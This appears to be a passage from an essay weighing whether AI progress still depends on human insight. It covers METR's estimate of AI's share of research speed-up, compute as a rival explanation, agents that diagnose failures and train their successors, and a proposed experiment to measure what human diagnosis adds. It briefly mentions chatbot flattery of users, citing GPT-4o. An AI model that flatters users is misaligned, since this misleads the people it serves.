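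The economist Karthik Tadepalli replied to METR that counting research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Training compute is only what a developer uses to train the model itself, so ruling it out doesn't rule out that the company also ran many more experiments. If, for illustration, experiment compute had grown to three times its old trend level, Cotra's formula implies that this alone would multiply the speed by √3, or about 1.7. Labour would then have to supply only the remaining factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the extra compute would get 53% of the credit and AI 47%.

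Tadepalli's objection is plausible because Anthropic gained access to a very large new cluster of chips in the second half of 2025. METR saw internal data on compute, which is a reason to take its estimate seriously, but METR also calls the estimate substantially uncertain. Some of the gain also depends on having both the agents and the chips, since agents that can run experiments all night are more useful to a company with spare chips.

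Even a share of 80% wouldn't show how many failures AI had diagnosed, because agents also do work that needn't start from a model's mistake, such as writing faster software and testing new methods.

### Whether progress still rests on human insight

Anthropic describes most progress in AI as incremental work, in which developers "scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again", and says that Claude now excels at this work. Suppose a model tests how well it handles spreadsheets, finds that it often selects the wrong columns, writes 500 practice tasks with a grader, and trains its successor on them. If the successor stops making the mistake, the gain still comes from correcting a failure, whether a person or a program found it.

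The argument that engineers remove the errors is therefore only partly right. Corrections may matter even more, since agents can work through far more failures than people have time for, but the insight behind those corrections would no longer have to come from people.

A counterargument is that people still choose the goals and the standards. They wrote the principles for Constitutional AI, Petri's instructions, and the rubric for the experiment with weak supervisors. Anthropic says that setting the direction was the only meaningful role people played in that experiment, but without it the agents would have had no goal. Standards matter most when what counts as a fault depends on values. Anyone can check that a model has miscounted the letters in "strawberry", but how freely a chatbot should praise its users' ideas depends on what people want from chatbots. Users' behaviour can be a poor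 guide to that, as it was with GPT-4o.

This is a good reason to say that people still matter, but it supports a much weaker claim than the original one. Setting goals involves important choices, but it is different from correcting failures. If people had to see each mistake and train it away, as Smith suspected, progress would depend on how many people were paying attention, and unnoticed failures would tend to remain. If people only set goals, one instruction can lead to thousands of corrections, including some for failures that no person knew about.

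The weaker claim also does not distinguish correction from scale. People chose GPT-3's task of predicting text, its training text, and its benchmarks. If choosing a goal were enough to credit a gain to human insight, every gain from a larger model would count too.

Some of this insight came from people. Models learned to find bugs partly from programs and explanations that people had written, and OpenAI's critic learned from bugs that contractors had planted. But human engineers also learn from teachers and textbooks, and we don't credit their teachers with every bug they fix. Chollet's distinction between situations new to a system and situations new to its developers is more useful than tracing where the insight came from. If a model finds and corrects a failure that no developer had thought of, the developers' foresight can't explain the new skill of the model's successor.

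How much human diagnosis still contributed at the end of 2026 probably depended on the type of failure. Agents could already diagnose some crashes and other faults where each attempted fix gives a clear result. People still seemed better at judging which results are odd and which explanations are worth pursuing. Anthropic thinks models may eventually acquire this judgement too, as they did the ability to explain jokes. Its test of next steps is some evidence for this, but the improvement from 51% to 64% covers only five months and cases in which the researcher had chosen badly.

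A developer could measure what human diagnosis still adds by adapting the experiment that would isolate correction. A team of people and a team of agents would each write practice tasks for the same failures. If the agents' tasks improved a model as much as the people's did, that kind of failure would no longer need human insight. The failures should include flattery and poor judgement as well as crashes and wrong sums, because agents would have the greatest advantage where a program can check the answer.
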